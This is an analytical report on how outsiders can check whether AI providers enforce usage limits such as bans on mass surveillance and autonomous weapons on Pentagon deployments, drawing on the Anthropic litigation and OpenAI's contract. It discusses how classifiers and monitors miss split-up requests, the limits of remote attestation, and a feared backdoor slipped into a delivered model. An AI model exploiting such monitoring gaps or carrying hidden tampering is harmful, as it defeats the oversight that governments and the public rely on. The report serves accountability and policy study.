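# How outsiders can verify that AI providers enforce usage limits on government customers

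## What has to be checked, and why it is hard

Companies that sell artificial intelligence to governments often say that customers may not use it for certain purposes. These usage limits, which companies often call "red lines", may appear in a published policy, in a contract, or only in an executive's public remarks. The best-known limits concern surveillance of a country's own population and weapons that select targets without human control. Telephone companies, cloud hosts and makers of surveillance equipment have made comparable promises, some of them long before companies sold language models to armies.

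In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified networks of the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War. The first limit in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is "No use of OpenAI technology for mass domestic surveillance." OpenAI wrote that its way of deploying the models would let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses this line. This means OpenAI could check compliance without relying on the Pentagon, but the statement gives outsiders no way to check OpenAI. The digital-rights group EFF objected that secret agreements and technical assurances "have never been enough to rein in surveillance agencies".

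The stranger in this example is an outsider, someone who belongs to neither the agency using the product nor the provider (the company that makes or runs it). Outsiders include journalists, researchers, courts, legislators and external auditors.

### Obeying a limit and enforcing it

An outsider might doubt that the agency obeys the limit, or that the provider would notice and act if the agency did not. These two doubts are easy to confuse.

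An agency's compliance with a usage limit is not evidence that the provider enforces it. An intelligence office that is barred from using a model on citizens' data might never do so, but that would be equally possible if the provider had no logs, no staff assigned to the account and no intention of ever objecting. Enforcement can also work when the agency disobeys, as when an analyst breaks the rule and loses access the next day because the provider noticed.

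Whether a provider enforces its usage limits depends partly on what it would do if a government customer broke them, which is hard to observe. In a year without violations, a provider that watches for them and one that can't detect them leave the same public record. To tell the two apart, an outsider has to examine how the provider detects violations and responds to them.

### Five questions

That machinery has five parts, and each can fail while the other four are in order.

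Outsiders have to check whether the terms of the signed contract include the limit. A chief executive can announce a limit that the contract omits or weakens with an exception. The contract may instead contain an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use the product for every purpose the law allows. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, refused the Pentagon's demand for such a clause in their 2026 dispute. If the contract doesn't match the announced limit, a provider could monitor every request carefully and still not enforce that limit, because it would be checking requests against the contract.

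Checking *configuration* means confirming that the provider is running the system it promised. Providers run a model with a safety stack, which consists of filters, monitoring and other safeguards, and the same model may come in several versions with different stacks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a mismatch from 2025, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the general commercial version of Claude instead of one tailored to government work. That mismatch was easy to notice because the model refused some of the agency's requests. A system looser than the contract promises is harder to notice, because it produces no such refusals and the customer has no reason to complain.

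The *monitoring* question is whether anyone records the use. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents out other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting under which AWS writes no requests or answers to durable storage. A filter may still stop a forbidden request as it arrives, but nobody can go back later and look for what the filter missed.

*Detection* means that someone recognises a violation. Providers leave much of this to classifiers, smaller models that label requests or answers as permitted or forbidden. A classifier that scores requests one at a time will probably allow "summarise these posts" and "match this name to an address", but a surveillance programme can consist of a hundred thousand such requests. A provider may therefore log every request without anyone noticing the programme.

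Outsiders have to check whether the provider acts when it finds a violation. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract over a breach, but *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that the conduct will already have occurred by then. Under standard federal contracts, a company in dispute with the government must usually keep performing and seek money afterwards. Under the looser agreements that the Pentagon often uses for prototypes, a company has whatever remedies it negotiated. A provider that catches a violation may therefore have no real sanction except dropping the customer, which it has obvious reasons to avoid.

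### What the provider can see

How many of these questions a provider can answer even for itself depends on where the model runs.

In a provider's ordinary cloud service, every request goes to computers the provider controls. This let OpenAI ban ChatGPT users who appeared to be developing tools for large-scale monitoring, including one who wanted project plans for a social media listening tool, purportedly for a government client. But OpenAI saw only part of the activity, because these users typically asked for help designing or promoting a tool and did not ask ChatGPT to do the monitoring. Customers can also limit what a provider's staff see. At Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through Azure, authorised employees may read flagged prompts, except those from customers it has approved for modified abuse monitoring.

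When one company hosts another's model, the host can see more of how the model is used than the developer can. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to two recent Claude models for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what a classifier flags. Anthropic receives none of this traffic, so it depends on AWS to notice when a customer breaches Anthropic's usage limits. Some eligible customers are exempt even from AWS's record-keeping until the end of 2026.

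A provider can also run its service inside a government cloud, a set of data centres reserved for public agencies. Microsoft states that not all of its abuse monitoring is switched on in its Azure Government cloud and that the customer must take reasonable measures to detect violations, which leaves the agency largely to monitor itself. Automatic filtering is on by default, though an agency can apply to have the filters changed, and no enabled feature of the OpenAI service there stores customer data at rest. This documentation covers models from 2025 and earlier, and arrangements vary between contracts. OpenAI, for example, says it runs and updates its own classifiers at the Pentagon.

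The provider sees least when its model runs on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or to the provider. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, Google surveys the site, a partner ships the racks, and someone downloads the software on a connected machine and carries it across on a portable drive. A checksum (a short code computed from a file) then confirms that the software arrived intact. This protects the customer but doesn't show Google what the customer does next. Google Cloud offers its Gemini models on this product, which has US authorisation for Secret and Top Secret missions. On an air-gapped network, the provider can vouch for the terms and for the configuration on the day of delivery, but it has to rely on the agency's word for everything after that.

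### What stands in the outsider's way

Providers have a limited view of how government customers use their models, and outsiders usually cannot find out even what the providers know. Classification is a government's legal power to restrict information to people it has authorised, on the ground that release would damage national security. It can cover the contract, the uses an agency makes of a model, and the fact that something went wrong. It took a freedom-of-information lawsuit to obtain some 400 pages of the Pentagon's contract papers with four AI companies, as the reporter Biddle (2026) describes in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Many pages were heavily redacted, and only OpenAI's papers included a contract for classified networks.

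The release did not settle what OpenAI had signed. One document asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed this was the executed contract but withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI and the Pentagon say it is a draft.

A gag order is a legal ban on revealing that a government demand was received. Unlike classification, which applies to information, a gag order applies to a particular recipient, which may be an ordinary company with no other connection to secret work. A government can compel a provider to do something the provider's own usage limits rule out, and then use a gag order to stop it from telling anyone.

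Trade secrecy is a milder obstacle. Providers guard the design of their classifiers from competitors, and US freedom-of-information law exempts confidential business information from disclosure. Providers also have a reasonable security concern, since publishing what triggers a filter would help people evade it.

Monitoring conflicts with customer privacy. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy far more than monitoring how a company trains a model. Commercial customers have objected. Under AWS's earlier terms, customers who wanted to use certain models on Bedrock had to let AWS share their prompts with the model's maker. Security researcher Chris Farris argued that Bedrock's whole value lay in its neutral position between customers and model makers (InfoQ, 2026). AWS now states that it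 shares no content with model makers. The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported that large firms, including two major defence contractors, were demanding new guarantees or cutting their use of the models because they feared what AI companies might learn from their data. An intelligence agency has even stronger reasons than these firms to keep its prompts private.

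An outsider could have every log and still not know whether a violation had occurred, because "surveillance" has no agreed meaning. The Decoder's *Anthropic restricts surveillance use of Claude models fueling tensions in Washington* noted that Anthropic's policy did not precisely define "domestic surveillance". According to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, the US government uses "gathering" for building databases about citizens in bulk and "collecting" only for searching them, which is how a Director of National Intelligence could deny under oath that the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. By the same account, bulk analysis of data bought from companies is also legal, so a person might call something mass surveillance that an agency's lawyers would not. Tillipman adds that bans on "intentional" surveillance are hard to apply, because if a broad task turns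 up information about particular citizens as a by-product, the parties can argue about whether the ban covers it.

### Outsiders with and without clearance

Some outsiders can examine classified material. In the United States, they include members of the congressional intelligence committees, their vetted staff, and the judges of the court that rules in secret on foreign-intelligence surveillance. A government could also give an outside auditor a security clearance. The cleared engineers OpenAI promised to assign to its Pentagon work are not outsiders, because they are OpenAI employees.

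A security clearance can give an outsider access to the evidence, but the outsider may have no right to share what they learn. Everyone else gets at best a conclusion without the evidence for it, so they have to judge the checker instead of the system. They need to know whether the cleared body saw logs or only heard a briefing, whether its staff could recognise misuse of a language model, and whether the law would have let it announce a violation. Without that information, a reassuring statement from the body is some evidence that the limits are enforced, but it is hard to say how much.

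### The means of checking

Outsiders can draw on several mechanisms. Court records are the filings, exhibits and sworn statements that a lawsuit makes public. Contract disclosure is the release of signed terms, either voluntarily by the parties or under a freedom-of-information law. In an internal review, the provider investigates its own conduct or pays someone else to do so. In whistleblowing, an insider reports suspected wrongdoing to an authority or the press. A transparency report is a company's periodic published count of government demands and its responses. A warrant canary is a regular statement that a company has received no secret order, and if the statement disappears, that suggests an order has arrived.

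The remaining mechanisms deal more directly with the system. An audit right is a legal or contractual power to inspect records or systems and check them against a promise. A usage log records who used a system, when and for what stated purpose. Remote attestation is a signed statement from a computer's hardware that identifies the software the computer is running.

None of these covers all five questions. Contract disclosure addresses the terms and can leave the other four questions unanswered. Remote attestation addresses configuration, but even a perfectly attested model can still be used for a forbidden task. Attestation also shifts trust to the makers of the hardware. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which proposes using it to let auditors and users verify safety tests, acknowledges that the method still depends on those makers.

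Ansari rated twenty technical mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. Fifteen already have a commercial basis in production, but Ansari judged none adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgement (a second rater checked seven of the twenty), so small differences between them deserve some caution. The finding about states is easier to accept, because an agency that owns the machines, guards the building and decides who may enter can interfere with most of what an outsider would want to measure.

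### Why silence proves little

Providers and agencies can often truthfully say that nobody has reported a violation. This is good evidence of compliance only if a violation would probably be discovered and reported.

A violation becomes public only if the system records it, someone recognises it and someone discloses it. How much an outsider can infer from a year without disclosures therefore depends on how reliable those steps are. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an outsider initially puts the chance that a violation occurred that year at 50 percent. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, about 73 percent of violations surface (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and a year of silence should lower the estimate to about 21 percent. If each step succeeds only 20 percent of the time, fewer than 1 percent surface, and silence should lower the estimate only to 49.8 percent. If any step always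 fails, silence should not change the estimate at all. An air-gapped network can keep the provider from recognising any violation, and classification or a gag order can prevent any disclosure.

OpenAI's published bans show that the whole chain works at least some of the time on its ordinary service, but a list of violations caught doesn't show how many were missed. Official inventories are of limited help. US agencies must publish the AI uses they consider non-classified, and a consolidated list for 2024 had more than 2,000 entries. But *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) notes that independent audits have found substantial underreporting even of these non-classified uses.

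## Anthropic's limits on classified networks

Much of what outsiders know about how Anthropic enforces its usage limits at the Pentagon comes from a lawsuit the company filed in March 2026 to overturn a government blacklist. The government had suggested that Anthropic might sabotage its own models. In response, Anthropic had to explain under oath how little it can see or do once the military has the models.

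### From contract to blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a group of models dedicated to national security work, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

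Anthropic's usage policy for classified networks was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For two years, nobody in government seems to have objected to these limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's records did not mention Anthropic as a supply-chain risk until after the dispute over the limits had become public.

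That argument began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted to replace every restriction with a clause allowing any lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended on different grounds. Anthropic argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. It also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. Better models would weaken this second argument but probably strengthen the first.

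On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued a memorandum instructing officials to put the "any lawful use" provision into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The provision had previously been the Pentagon's negotiating position, but after the memorandum officials could not let Anthropic keep its two limits without disobeying the Secretary.

At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors and would never give any of them a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

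Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a supplier out of defence work because of dangers such as sabotage or spying. The Pentagon used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, identified only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers.

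### What Anthropic can see and do

Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August. Her order describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept a usage policy.

Little of the real-time layer remains on Claude Gov. A monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block a request or change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Lin did not identify anyone who does read them. The scores could help catch misuse if someone, such as a Pentagon office, reviews them, but otherwise the monitor adds nothing to enforcement. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone reviews the scores, and on this evidence Anthropic can't either.

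The remaining limit is the usage policy, which Lin called "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic, she wrote, "is incapable of enforcing it technologically" and lacks "direct visibility" into how the Pentagon uses the model. The company cannot view the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. To change anything, it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before the Pentagon approves it for use. Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests.

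Of the five questions, the one about terms has a favourable answer in the order, because both limits were in the policy that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted. The answers on monitoring, detection and response are unfavourable. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to build profiles of a million Americans, Anthropic would have had no technical means of finding out, and it could not have shut the model off even if it had found out some other way.

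This weakens one of Amodei's public assurances. He said in his 26 February statement that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations", but a company that can't see individual operations would rarely have had a chance to object.

A provider without technical access can still learn from people how its model is being used. The court file contains one thin example, the only documented case of anyone at Anthropic questioning a particular military use. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War who negotiated with Anthropic, said in a sworn declaration that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation when speaking to a software vendor that supports Pentagon operations. Lin could not establish whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the operation's legality or morality, or something else. Anthropic did nothing to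 stop the use, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

### Two courts, two kinds of influence

The California case depended partly on what Anthropic could do to a model after delivery, because the Pentagon had based its justification on that. The whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated 2 March, which warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Michael repeated the warning about interference in a declaration on 17 March but left it out of his next one a week later. Government lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that they feared Anthropic might secretly poison a future version before handing it over.

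Lin also found the new theory unpersuasive. The Pentagon tests each model and decides when to install it, and many software suppliers could try to hide something in an update. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining claim was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, but Lin found that this distrust came mainly from the company's public criticism. She ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. She also ruled that the statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, is aimed at covert sabotage, not at an open refusal of contract terms.

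The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic challenged it in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The government argued there that the California decision was irrelevant. Its lawyers called the two designations "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

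On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a national security risk (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). He pointed to the influence Anthropic exerts before delivery. The company builds restrictions into Claude to stop it from doing certain tasks, and these had more than once blocked tasks that government users wanted done. The parties had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation. On this reasoning, Anthropic could be a risk even if it had no way to control Claude remotely.

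The majority, Katsas and Rao, also rejected Lin's view that the department was punishing Anthropic for speech. They saw the department as reacting to a supplier's refusal of a term the department considered essential. They found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest its exclusion.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the Act's definition of a supply chain risk and whether Anthropic's conduct fits it, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's database of court cases. She had criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May.

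Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same panel or all its active judges. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's central complaint, that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The request was still pending in the second half of November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a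 small sample. For now, the 2018 Act designation stands and the other one does not.

The two courts may agree on the technical facts. A company can shape what a model refuses to do through training, even if it has no access to the model after deployment. The courts differ over how much testing can show. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each model on the kinds of task it plans to use it for, and that the government had produced no evidence that such tests would miss tampering. The judges in Washington were less confident. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas at the May hearing worrying that "the model is still unpredictable", and Rao calling it "a fundamental black box".

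If the Pentagon can't be sure what restrictions the model contains, even with the model on its own machines and its own staff running the tests, an outside auditor would struggle to confirm that a promised restriction is there.

### Why enforcement can look like a threat

In its case against Anthropic, the government objected to nearly every means a provider might use to enforce a usage limit. Michael described the limits in the contract as an attempt to gain "an operational veto". By his account, Anthropic's leaders said in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. His memorandum recast this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The government treated the executive's question about one operation as further evidence of hostility. If Anthropic had been able to switch off a deployed model,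 that would have been the backdoor the government feared. Refusals trained into the model, the only safeguard that stays with it on an air-gapped network, helped the government persuade the D.C. Circuit.

Anthropic's strongest defence against the charge of sabotage was therefore that it can't see or touch the model, which is also why it can't enforce its limits. This defence weakens as a provider gets better at enforcement. If Anthropic could read the risk scores and suspend an account, it would have a running record of what military analysts were asking about and could cut them off during an operation. That could alarm a defence ministry even if it believed the supplier meant no harm, because a spy might recruit one of the supplier's employees, or a classifier might mistake a lawful strike plan for a forbidden one and block it at a critical moment.

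Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit in April, shows which side of this trade-off the company chose. It argues, among other things, that Hegseth should have considered milder steps before exclusion, including "operational controls". Such controls would presumably have reassured the Pentagon by giving it even more control over the model, but they would not have helped Anthropic notice a violation.

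The dilemma may not be as tight as the litigation made it look. A provider could monitor how a model is used without being able to stop it, and the fear of interruption applies only to the power to stop it. For example, the provider could receive risk scores a month late, through employees with security clearances, and have no ability to interfere with the model. That would still expose secrets to the company, so a government might prefer to let an inspector general or a congressional committee read the scores instead. Remote attestation might help with part of the problem, because it would not give the provider a way into the system. None of these arrangements appears in the California court's account of Claude Gov. The Pentagon's position may also be more flexible than its memorandum suggests, since OpenAI says it runs its own safeguards on the Pentagon's networks, though Amodei called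 the supposed safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

### Who should decide on military use

Much of the government's case does not depend on Claude posing a technical risk. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive who sets the wrong usage limits. Katsas and Rao wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the competing risks.

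Thayer (2026) made a practical version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the supplier of a critical tool keeps control over lawful military uses of it. The point has some force, because an officer planning an operation around Claude needs to know in advance whether the use is permitted, and two reasonable lawyers could read "lethal autonomous warfare" differently. The parties' dispute over the overseas operation shows that such disagreements can arise.

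Anthropic's opponents sometimes understate how much it concedes. Its brief says that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier. A company that declines one kind of work and offers to leave has not taken a decision away from anybody if the customer can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth said the Pentagon could. This argument would be weaker if one company's model were far ahead of the rest, or if every capable supplier insisted on the same limits, because refusing to supply would then come close to deciding policy.

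Democratic control also includes Congress, which attached conditions to the § 3252 power that Hegseth used. The Secretary must tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not be enough. Lin found that Hegseth had sent six identical notices that did not discuss such measures. An any-lawful-use clause protects the public only as far as legislators have already addressed the use in question, and Anthropic doubts that they have done so for AI surveillance.

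Several commentators have distinguished the government's concern from its response. Lawfare's analysis granted that Claude raises real questions for the government about vendor reliability, but concluded that the designation went beyond what the statute allows. Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* to officials making "flimsy allegations" of security threats against businesses and attacking them on social media. The distinction seems right. The principle that elected officials decide is persuasive about who may authorise a military operation, but it is a poor reason for barring a company from unrelated business because it turned down a contract term. The government itself stopped defending that part of Hegseth's announcement.

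Accepting the government's principle in full would not remove the need to check whether the Pentagon follows the law. If the provider has no part in checking, that work falls to Congress, the courts and internal inspectors.

### A lawsuit as a source of evidence

The public learned that Anthropic can't read the output of its own monitor for Claude Gov, which companies do not usually announce, because its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said so in a sworn declaration. The government's reasons also became public through the lawsuit. The Pentagon had set them out in a written determination dated 3 March, but Anthropic did not receive it until 19 March, ten days after suing. The government then placed the entire administrative record, the official file behind the decision, on the court's public docket. It included months of emails between Amodei and Michael. Anyone could watch the hearing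 by video, and Roger Parloff of Lawfare posted a running account of it.

Ramasamy's declaration deserves more trust than a company's ordinary statements about itself, because false statements in a declaration can bring criminal penalties and the Pentagon had a strong reason to look for them. Its original case depended on Anthropic having access to deployed models, and because the Pentagon runs the networks, it could have checked. It dropped the claim instead of contesting Ramasamy's account, which is about as good a confirmation as outsiders are likely to get without inspecting the system themselves.

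Some caution is still warranted because Lin decided the case on written evidence without a trial, so no lawyer cross-examined Ramasamy in front of a jury. "Undisputed" in such a ruling means that the other side did not contest a fact, and parties can have many reasons not to contest one. Anthropic also had a motive to stress how little it could see, since any hint of access would have helped the government. But the admission is somewhat easier to believe because it embarrasses Anthropic in public, where the company would rather appear able to enforce its well-known red lines.

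The more serious limitation is that courts gather only the facts that the legal claims require. These claims concerned retaliation, fair procedure and the meaning of two statutes, so neither side had to show whether the military had ever used Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Anthropic had no logs that could settle this, and the Pentagon had no reason to volunteer any. Outsiders can learn a good deal from the hundreds of pages of filings about Anthropic's inability to detect a violation, but nothing about whether one has occurred.

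Outsiders also can't count on a lawsuit of this kind when it would be useful. This one required a supplier willing to sue one of its largest potential customers, over a penalty that it expected to cost billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, and a company with that fear may prefer to accept the terms it is offered. A provider that accepts an any-lawful-use clause has no dispute to take to court, and its arrangements stay private.

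The details of Anthropic's limits might also have stayed private. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." If they had closed the deal that week, Ramasamy would probably not have made a declaration, and nobody outside the two organisations would have heard about the risk scores.

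## OpenAI's and Google's Pentagon contracts

OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted the any-lawful-use clause that Anthropic refused. None has had to sue the Pentagon, so none has had to describe its arrangements under oath. Outsiders have had to piece these contracts together from excerpts OpenAI chose to publish, papers released in a freedom-of-information lawsuit, entries in procurement databases and a leak.

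### What OpenAI published

OpenAI signed its agreement on 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's blacklisting, and published a statement about it the next day. OpenAI listed three prohibited uses of its technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and making high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a "social credit" system.

OpenAI presented the contract as one of several protections. The Pentagon reaches the models through the cloud, and OpenAI does not install them on "edge devices", computers built into equipment such as drones. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack and says it will not supply a version with the guardrails off. Engineers with security clearances help the military use the models, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop". OpenAI's claim that it can "independently verify" compliance rests on this arrangement,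 including its ability to run and update its own classifiers.

If this description is accurate, OpenAI can check on the Pentagon much better than Anthropic can, since Anthropic can't read even Claude Gov's risk scores. But these checks are independent of the Pentagon, not of OpenAI, and OpenAI's statement doesn't promise to publish its findings or admit an outside auditor. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who believes that "the world should not have to rely on trust in AI labs".

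OpenAI also argued that its models could not power fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need a model on board. This argument is reasonable for a drone that has to keep working after it loses its radio link, but less convincing for a weapon that stays connected, since a model in the cloud could choose a target and send the coordinates.

### The limits as written

The statement quoted several passages of the contract. They allow the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes" and define each of the three limits more narrowly than the announcement did.

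| Limit as OpenAI announced it | Corresponding contract wording |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities" |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent directing of them where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over of decisions "that require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities" |

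On weapons and automated decisions, this wording adds little to existing rules. It bars the model from replacing a human only where another rule already requires a human, and the Pentagon itself writes one of those rules, "Department policy".

The surveillance wording is harder to parse. The phrase "as consistent with these authorities" could mean that existing law forbids unconstrained monitoring, or that the contract forbids only the monitoring that existing law forbids. The authorities include the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence gathering. Laperruque (2026) points out in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* that the executive order has served as the basis for programmes that collected data on millions of people, and that the government collected Americans'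 phone records in bulk for a decade under a provision of FISA. The National Security Agency (NSA) ran these programmes, and OpenAI says its contract doesn't cover the NSA, but the programmes still show how much monitoring officials have been willing to call lawful.

OpenAI's customers reacted badly to the deal, and early reports cited by EFF put the rise in ChatGPT app removals at nearly 300 percent. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went back to Emil Michael to rework the terms. On 2 March, OpenAI published additional wording that prohibits anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also includes the Pentagon's understanding that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through personal data bought from companies. The earlier text had mentioned only "private information",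 which Axios noted would have left out location, browsing and financial records bought from data brokers. The two sides had not yet formally signed the new wording when OpenAI published it.

The addition is an improvement, because purchased data was a major issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. But much of its value depends on the meaning of "intentionally" and "deliberate", because the government has long described its collection of Americans' data as incidental. Laperruque cites US Special Operations Command, which bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 percent of them were Americans, the military acquired location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without "deliberate" tracking of any of them.

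The government has long held that "surveillance" covers collecting data but not searching it later. The new wording may cover searches too, since it also mentions "tracking", "monitoring" and the "use" of purchased data, but the published excerpts define none of these terms. Laperruque asks whether the military could use OpenAI's tools to build profiles of people who had visited certain websites, or to run threat assessments before sending troops to an American city. Most people would call the profiles monitoring, but a government lawyer could argue that they only analyse data the government already has.

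### Law that can change, and law that outsiders can't read

Critics also worried that the government could loosen the contract's limits by loosening its own rules. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not widen what the Pentagon may do. The published excerpts identify only one policy by date, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons, and refer to others in general terms, such as "applicable DoD directives". Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology saw nothing in the released text that would stop those policies from changing (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*). An unpublished clause may fix them in place, but as Tillipman says, nobody can assess that without the full agreement.

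Fixing the law in place would protect against looser rules in future, but not against practices that are already lawful, such as buying data about Americans from brokers. It also wouldn't settle how the Pentagon reads the law. According to Laperruque, the executive branch has never published why it thinks such purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment, and no independent court has ruled on them. A limit based on "applicable laws" therefore depends partly on legal opinions that outsiders aren't allowed to see, and publishing the whole contract would not reveal them.

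The exclusion of intelligence agencies is also uncertain. OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" that agencies such as the NSA would not use its services without a new agreement, but the contract wording OpenAI quoted does not include this promise. Laperruque asks what happens in a joint task force that includes intelligence staff, and whether an excluded agency could ask another part of the Pentagon to run a task for it.

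Tillipman considers the safety stack possibly the most meaningful protection on paper, because it could stop a forbidden use as it happens. She asks which provision would prevail if the stack blocked something that the any-lawful-use clause permits. The answer is not in the published excerpts. Altman told staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped that having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". Judging by these remarks, the safeguards seem to depend at least partly on the Pentagon's willingness to tolerate them.

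### What the freedom-of-information lawsuit produced

OpenAI chose which passages of its contract to quote, so an independent copy would be valuable. The news outlet The Intercept, with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, brought a freedom-of-information lawsuit to try to get one. The more than 400 pages released cover the agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in 2025 and later amendments to them.

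The papers show how closely the companies and the military work together. Biddle reports that the Pentagon could brief the companies on its missions and on threats, and that the companies promised training, advice on AI strategy and forecasts of the risks new models might bring. They also agreed to join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. The government blacked out the descriptions of several later additions to the work, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

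The most relevant document is OpenAI's amendment of 27 February, which covers classified networks. It confirms that OpenAI engineers will work inside the military, possibly at combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations). Their job is to help government staff install and use the system. They might well notice misuse, but the released text does not list looking for it among their duties.

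The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. This may be the section outsiders most need, since it could set out what OpenAI is allowed to log and review. But it could equally describe how the Pentagon oversees OpenAI's system.

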